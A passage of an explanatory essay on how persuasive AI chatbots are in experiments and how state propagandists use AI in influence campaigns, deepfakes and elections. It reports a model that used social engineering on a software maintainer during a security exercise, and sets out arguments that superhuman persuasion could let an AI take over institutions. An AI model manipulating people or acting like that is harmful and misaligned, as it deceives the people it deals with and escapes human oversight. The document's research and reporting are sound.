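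Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The result therefore holds without deception about the chatbot's purpose, though it depends on people agreeing to hear the whole argument.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade in competitions or for a living. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

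| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies for the experiment, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could have been chance. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

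The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. This suggests that the AI had no special understanding of how minds work. The rules also slowed the humans down, since they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer, both of which a professional influence operation could do.

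The last experiment used real money. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had previously raised funds for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI's increase was more than three times as large, but the sums were tiny, and canvassers usually work face to face.

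Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the appeals for money, neither the canvassers nor the AI had any detectable effect on a new donation.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The experiments described so far put people into conversations designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

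Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. These figures can't be compared with the points in the other studies, which measure movement along a scale. In standard deviations, a common unit for comparing effects, the conversation's effect was about ten times as large (0.36 against 0.034).

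Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an argument. This is reasonable, although the comparison probably favors the open conversation slightly. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The covert chatbot also had to wait for users to bring up economic policy, which many people seldom discuss with a chatbot.

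The PLA worries that Chinese users of Western chatbots will absorb Western values without noticing. This result suggests the effect over two months would be small, at least on a single policy. But a one-point shift among all voters could decide a close election, and nobody knows whether the effect would keep growing over years of use.

### Personal tailoring

PLA writers hope that AI will fit messages to each person, and Robert Green assumes that it can in his definition of cognitive warfare. The experiments give little support to the idea that such tailoring is decisive. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tailored messages by giving models a participant's opinion and reasons, by training them on conversations labelled with facts such as age, ideology and party, and by choosing replies with a scoring model that used the same data. Tailoring increased persuasion by 0.43 points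 on average, and no version increased it by more than one point.

Argyle and colleagues (2025), like Hackenburg's team, found no evidence that tailored messages did much better than a single generic one. They also found that interaction with the AI added little, which conflicts with the clear advantage for conversation in Hackenburg's much larger study.

One likely explanation is that a good argument works on most people. A chatbot can also respond to what someone has just told it, which leaves less for a profile to add. Neither study gave the AI years of browsing records or private messages, so richer data might help more. Profiles might also help in choosing whom to approach or in making a fake account look like a neighbour's, which these experiments did not measure. But an army that collects personal records to write better arguments may be wasting its effort.

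In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's existing views in personalised conversations. The AI reduced people's confidence in those views for up to 21 days but showed no sign of increasing it. This fits du Cluzel's idea of an attack on trust, since doubt seems easier to produce than confidence.

### The argument that superhuman persuasion could be catastrophic

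Superhuman persuasion is the ability of an AI to change minds or behaviour more effectively than the best human persuaders. AI already does this in typed conversations with strangers about policy. People who fear a catastrophe have a much broader ability in mind.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, and that it might lead to "some very strange outcomes". In October 2026 Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive AI would overwhelm many people, perhaps including himself. Tadepalli (2026) quotes both men in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* but is sceptical that such persuasive power has shown up outside experiments.

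Linch (2026) makes a fuller case in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought. He imagines an AI much better at politics than Bill Clinton and at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, and thinks it could be central to many of the earliest ways AI might take over. He also worries about less severe outcomes, such as false beliefs that make people worse at managing the arrival of powerful AI.

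The general argument has four premises: AI's skill at persuasion will keep rising past the human level, AI will reach large numbers of people, defences will lag behind, and control over minds will give control over institutions. If all four hold, an AI, or someone directing it, could take over governments, companies and armies without using force.

Progress so far supports the first premise, about skill. Tadepalli cites a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was on average about as persuasive as humans, and by 2026 it was beating champion debaters. It is less clear how much more persuasive AI will become. It beat the debaters by writing more and faster, and people can only read so much. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 estimates also imply that ten times the computing power would add only 1.6 points.

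Those estimates cover only one kind of persuasion, though, and later models could exceed them. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that actually benefits both parties. An AI that was far better than people at finding such actions could be very persuasive without deceiving anyone. The policy experiments could not detect this ability because the AI could offer only arguments.

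The evidence that AI can change people's minds is weakest for the public at large. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish receiving a message from accepting it, and most experiments guarantee that people receive it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports their estimate with the cost of reaching people included: $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. That saving is useful but not revolutionary. Participants in experiments are paid to engage with the messages, but people targeted by a hostile state can ignore them. In one American campaign in 2026, only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied to the campaign's chatbot.

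There are two ways around this obstacle. Companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience of hundreds of millions, although the eight-week experiment suggests that covert argument would change users' minds slowly. An AI might also need to persuade only a few people who control something important. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a model that, while trying to solve a security exercise, used social engineering to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Results from mass audiences are of little use for judging this kind of risk.

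The evidence on defences is mixed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models told to promote the theory could raise belief in it substantially, much as models told to argue against it could lower belief. Later corrections reversed the increase, and instructing the models to use only accurate information greatly reduced it. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

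Most of these defences work only if whoever builds or runs the model cooperates, and an attacker can train a small open model for persuasion and leave the defences out. Audiences also cannot be relied on to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

The experiments provide the least evidence on the premise about **control of institutions**. Donating part of a £1 bonus is real behaviour, but it is very different from disobeying an order or handing over a password. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but information-dense conversations, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at producing action.

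Institutions also have rules, audits and rival factions that can persuade people too. Someone who wants control might get around these without changing many private opinions. Linch gives the example of a coup, in which each general may join because he believes the others will. Hackenburg and colleagues think that if both sides of a dispute have access to the best AI, power could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. That could seriously concentrate power even if no AI ever became irresistibly persuasive.

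In a note added to his article in December 2026, Linch says superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before AI fully automates AI research. He also thinks current systems are worse than professionals at real-world persuasion. Part of his evidence is that industries that depend on persuasion have not adopted AI unusually fast.

Developers have disagreed about whether a model's ability to persuade should be grounds for holding back its release. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in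 high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. A nine-minute chat about British policy is not enough to determine whether a model meets that threshold.

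## AI in real influence campaigns, wars and elections

Participants in persuasion experiments were paid for their attention, but a real campaign has to find an audience, keep its accounts from being deleted and compete with everything else online. Most of what outsiders know about how AI helps with these tasks comes from campaigns that were detected.

### How campaigns come to light

AI developers have the closest view of influence campaigns because propagandists type their plans into chatbots. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that propagandists working for the Iranian state used Anthropic's Claude to help write the principles behind their campaigns and arrange the Supreme Leader's funeral.

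AI developers can observe only their own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. The user also described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese AI models running on local machines, which developers cannot monitor. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable the company found, not as typical misuse.

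Social media companies see which accounts post, but usually not how the operators made the posts. Intelligence agencies may see more, but they seldom explain how they count. Academics publish their methods, but they often can't tell who runs the accounts they study. *Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) compared posts from a 2016 presidential debate with posts from a 2024 debate. Posts on the same subject had almost identical wording in 2016 but widely varied wording in 2024, which Cho and Yoon consider consistent with generative AI. However, the 2016 posts all came from a known Russian operation, while the 2024 posts came from a general collection about the election, and ordinary people writing their own posts would also vary in their wording.

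### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence on how AI changes an influence campaign comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian network and began using AI partway through its campaign. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the site in *Generative propaganda*. DC Weekly's journalists were fictional, and its main purpose was apparently to make invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, look credible. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated the false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

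Until September 2023 the operators filled the rest of the site by copying articles almost word for word from outlets such as the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles instead. The date is clear because the copied text stopped and the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one that the article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. The model also scored source articles for importance, which probably helped the operators choose among them.

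Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. After switching to the AI model, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the switch. A statistical measure of topic diversity also rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and guns, crime and international news took up more of the coverage. The operators could now draw on mainstream American news and Russian-language state media, since they could use the model to add the slant and translate the text.

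To test persuasion, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and asked 880 American adults how far they agreed with an article's main claim after reading it. Articles from both periods raised agreement, the older ones slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators produce more material without measurably lowering its quality, but it did not make the material more persuasive.

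Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed at the site that month. Their survey also can't show what the site's real readers thought. The rewritten articles probably served as background for the invented stories, which were the ones that spread.

NBC News's *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) reports that the analytics company Graphika examined nine other established influence operations, some of them linked to China and Russia, and found that all were using more generative AI and many used it badly. Lower costs may matter more than quality. An investigator quoted in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) thinks generative AI has made influence operations cheap enough for many more firms to sell them as a service.

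### How many people the campaigns reached

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform, and nobody outside it picks up the material. A campaign reaches Category 4 when mainstream media carry its material, Category 5 when prominent people amplify it, and Category 6 when it leads to a policy response or a call for violence. The scale measures how far material spreads but not whether it changes anyone's mind.

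The Decoder reported that none of the campaigns in OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, published in May 2024, rose above Category 2. The results in 2026 were more varied. Besides the February report, OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* in October.

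| Operation and month of report | What the operators did | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", February | Defended an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", February | Praised Russia in African media under the name of an invented academic | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
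| Two Chinese campaigns, June | Criticised American data centres, tariffs and technology policy | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August | Promoted a Russian-backed "expert community" | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| "Bogus Bylines", October | Pitched Iranian articles to editors under seven false names | Almost 100 articles in small and medium outlets | 4 |
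| "Dark Clark", October | Ran a Russian front organisation in Latin America | Press in Peru and Poland; a reaction from a member of the European Parliament | 5 |

The campaigns that reached real news outlets did best, and OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 operations it has exposed. The quality of the AI's writing seems to have mattered much less. In one case from February, a user linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X. An account with more than 600,000 followers posted the most popular one, which got over 150,000 views, while an account with 827 followers posted the least popular, which got 57.

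"Dark Clark" is probably the best-documented campaign of 2026, because its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They ran a "Social Research Center" through a fake persona named Mia Clark. Much of the centre's published work was original research by local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

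In May 2026, the operators sent a forged email posing as the education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. Stories about this appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and the operators described it as their biggest success. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The email could have been forged without modern AI, and OpenAI concluded that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

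OpenAI has a stake in this subject. Its June report covered attacks on data centres and on OpenAI itself, and described the company's products as "democratic AI". The report still gave the campaigns the lowest possible rating.

### Taiwan's count of cognitive warfare

In a report on China's "cognitive warfare", Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 in 2024, and more than 2.314 million pieces of disinformation, up from 2.159 million, according to the Taipei Times. The bureau says China uses AI to generate realistic content and uses data analysis to target it. It also says that during military exercises in April 2025, Chinese operators hijacked more than a dozen accounts on a popular Taiwanese bulletin board and spread a false claim that China had blockaded the island's gas shipments.

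The number of accounts rose by 62 per cent but the number of messages by only 7 per cent, so the average account produced about a third less. China may have spread its work over more accounts to avoid detection, or the bureau may have become better at finding them. Neither figure measures how many Taiwanese read or believed the messages. The bureau seems to regard most of the material as minor, since government agencies received reports of only about 3,200 items, or roughly one in 700.

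Measuring the effect would require comparing people who saw the material with similar people who did not. Doublethink Lab, which analysed the GoLaxy leak, has come closest, with a telephone survey. It found that supporters of Taiwan's opposition parties and people who got their news from influencers tended to agree more with rumours linked to China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* acknowledges that this is a correlation. People who already distrust the government may seek out sources that agree with them. The institute also notes that Doublethink Lab has ties to the governing party, whose candidate for mayor of Taipei in 2026, Puma Shen, is a prominent researcher on Chinese disinformation.

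Before the local elections of November 2026, the bureau forecast that China would use deepfakes, false opinion polls and illegal betting rings, along with subsidised trips to China and purchases of farm produce. By April it had identified about 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 disputed messages, according to the Taipei Times. This warning came seven months before the vote, so it isn't evidence of what happened in it. Independent analysis tends to take longer. For example, Doublethink Lab published its study of the November 2022 local elections in 2023.

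### Deepfakes in a war and in elections

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers broke into the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 and posted a deepfake of President Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head fitted badly on the body and the voice was too deep. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake was likely, and Zelensky answered it with a video of his own the same day. There is no record of any unit surrendering because of it.

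In 2024, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik found no good evidence for the claim, made by some foreign commentators, that a deepfake had swung Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023. Two days before the vote, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. It appeared during a legal pause in campaigning, which made it harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five points, but Smer had led most polls that year, and nobody measured how many voters heard the clip and changed their minds.

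AI disinformation was a much smaller problem in the 2024 elections than many people had expected. In January, a political consultant used a clone of Joe Biden's voice in phone calls that discouraged New Hampshire Democrats from voting in the primary, which Biden won easily. Meta reported at the end of the year that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated on political and social topics during major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. One of the best-known Russian fakes of the American campaign, a video of someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania, was staged on camera rather than generated with AI.

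*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, 2025) helps explain this record. It draws on interviews with people who make or fight propaganda in India and Taiwan, and finds that deception was not the main reason for using AI. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. AI was more useful for translating material and evading detection. Daepp argues that the word "deepfake" has too much influence on what defenders prepare for.

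### Are the fears overblown?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. People who want misinformation can already find more than they can read, so a larger supply should not raise consumption much. Better fakes add little, because crude ones already satisfy an audience that wants to believe them. Tailored messages also work less well than their sellers claim. Simon and Altay renewed the argument in 2025, after the 2024 elections, and added that votes depend mostly on things a propagandist cannot easily change, such as party loyalty. In a 2026 article, Simon accepts that AI has become worryingly persuasive, and bases his argument more on how hard it is to get anyone to listen.

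Critics can object that this evidence comes largely from early models. This is a good objection to the claim about quality, because the software that rewrote articles for DC Weekly was far weaker than the models that now beat champion debaters. It is less convincing about reach, because propagandists had much better models in 2026 than in 2023 and most of their social media posts still had few readers.

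A second objection is that investigators catch the clumsy campaigns and miss the skillful ones. That is very likely true, but it doesn't show how many skillful ones there are or whether they work. A hidden campaign that changed millions of people's views would probably leave some trace in opinion polls, but one aimed at a few hundred officials or officers might not.

A harder objection to answer is that people may come to distrust genuine evidence. When John Twomey and colleagues studied tweets about deepfakes in the Ukraine war, they found users dismissing real footage as fake. Politicians can take advantage of such doubt. In experiments by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues, politicians who falsely called a true scandal "misinformation" gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. Josh Goldstein told Georgetown's McCourt School that exposing propaganda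 can also reduce trust, which some states want. A government that announces it has found millions of pieces of disinformation may therefore help its adversary slightly, even if its count is accurate.

None of this shows that AI has caused trust to collapse, and people had many reasons to distrust the news before 2022. But the "overblown" argument is strongest for effects on votes and beliefs, and a general loss of trust would not show up in either.

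### Why a persuasive model can have little influence

A rough estimate of a campaign's influence is the number of people it reaches, times the share who engage with it, times the effect on each person who engages. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Chatbot accounts | The same, with a model twice as persuasive | A false story in the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
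| Share who engage | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Votes changed per person engaged | 5 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Votes changed** | **1,000** | **2,000** | **1,000** |

The chatbot is very persuasive, but 98 per cent of the people it contacts ignore it, so it changes only 1,000 votes in an election with ten million voters. The press story has a fiftieth of the effect on each reader but changes as many votes because it reaches fifty times as many people as engage with the chatbot. An operator might therefore reasonably choose to look for an editor who will publish the story without checking it, rather than for a better model.

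Russia's 2016 influence operation shows that the number of people reached can be a misleading measure of influence. The operation had a staff of 400 and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. On Twitter, however, Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to its posts, and that exposure had no measurable relationship with changes in attitudes or voting.

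The calculation does not account for effects fading before polling day, which would lower the totals. But 537 votes in Florida decided the American presidency in 2000, so even 1,000 can matter in the right place. AI can also raise the first number in the calculation by running more accounts for the same money, at least until the platforms delete them. The calculation does not apply to campaigns that need to deceive only one person, such as a general.

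### Responses

The European Union's term, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), covers intentional, coordinated manipulation, whether or not the content is false. This definition fits the campaigns of 2026 well. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, including real scholarship published under the wrong names. One of the Chinese campaigns linked to legitimate news stories about electricity prices. A fact-checker would find little to correct in either case, because the deception was about who was speaking. The definition also excludes citizens who honestly hold the same opinions. Its weakness, also seen in Taiwan, is in measuring effect, since the EU's regular threat reports mostly count incidents and channels.

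In October 2024, NATO adopted an approach to "information threats" that has much in common with the EU's. Its four parts are understanding, preventing, containing and recovering from the threats. Most of this is monitoring, communication and cooperation with civilian bodies, and a government could do all of it without a concept of cognitive warfare.

In the United States, by contrast, the FBI, the State Department and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, have each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign campaigns, Axios reported. Officials in the Trump administration argued that such work had turned into censorship of Americans. That concern deserves an answer, but the cuts also weakened the government's ability to identify foreign campaigns. In October 2024, before the cuts, federal agencies identified the Pennsylvania ballot video as Russian within about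 a day. While these civilian offices have shrunk, Congress has asked the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare.

DKI APCSS (2026), a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, offers Taiwan's civilian response to online fraud as a model for the cognitive domain. A coordinating office of ten people brought together ministries, banks and social media companies, without involving the military or the intelligence services. The office tracked results as well as activity, publishing both the money lost and the number of cases handled. Losses fell by half in the first year. The effects of propaganda would be much harder to track, because it has no equivalent of stolen money.

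Armies have a role in countering fakes aimed at their own soldiers, as in Ukraine in 2022, and they can prepare by warning troops and keeping a trusted channel open. But most of the successful campaigns of 2026 depended on editors who did not check bylines, and an army in a democracy should not supervise editors.
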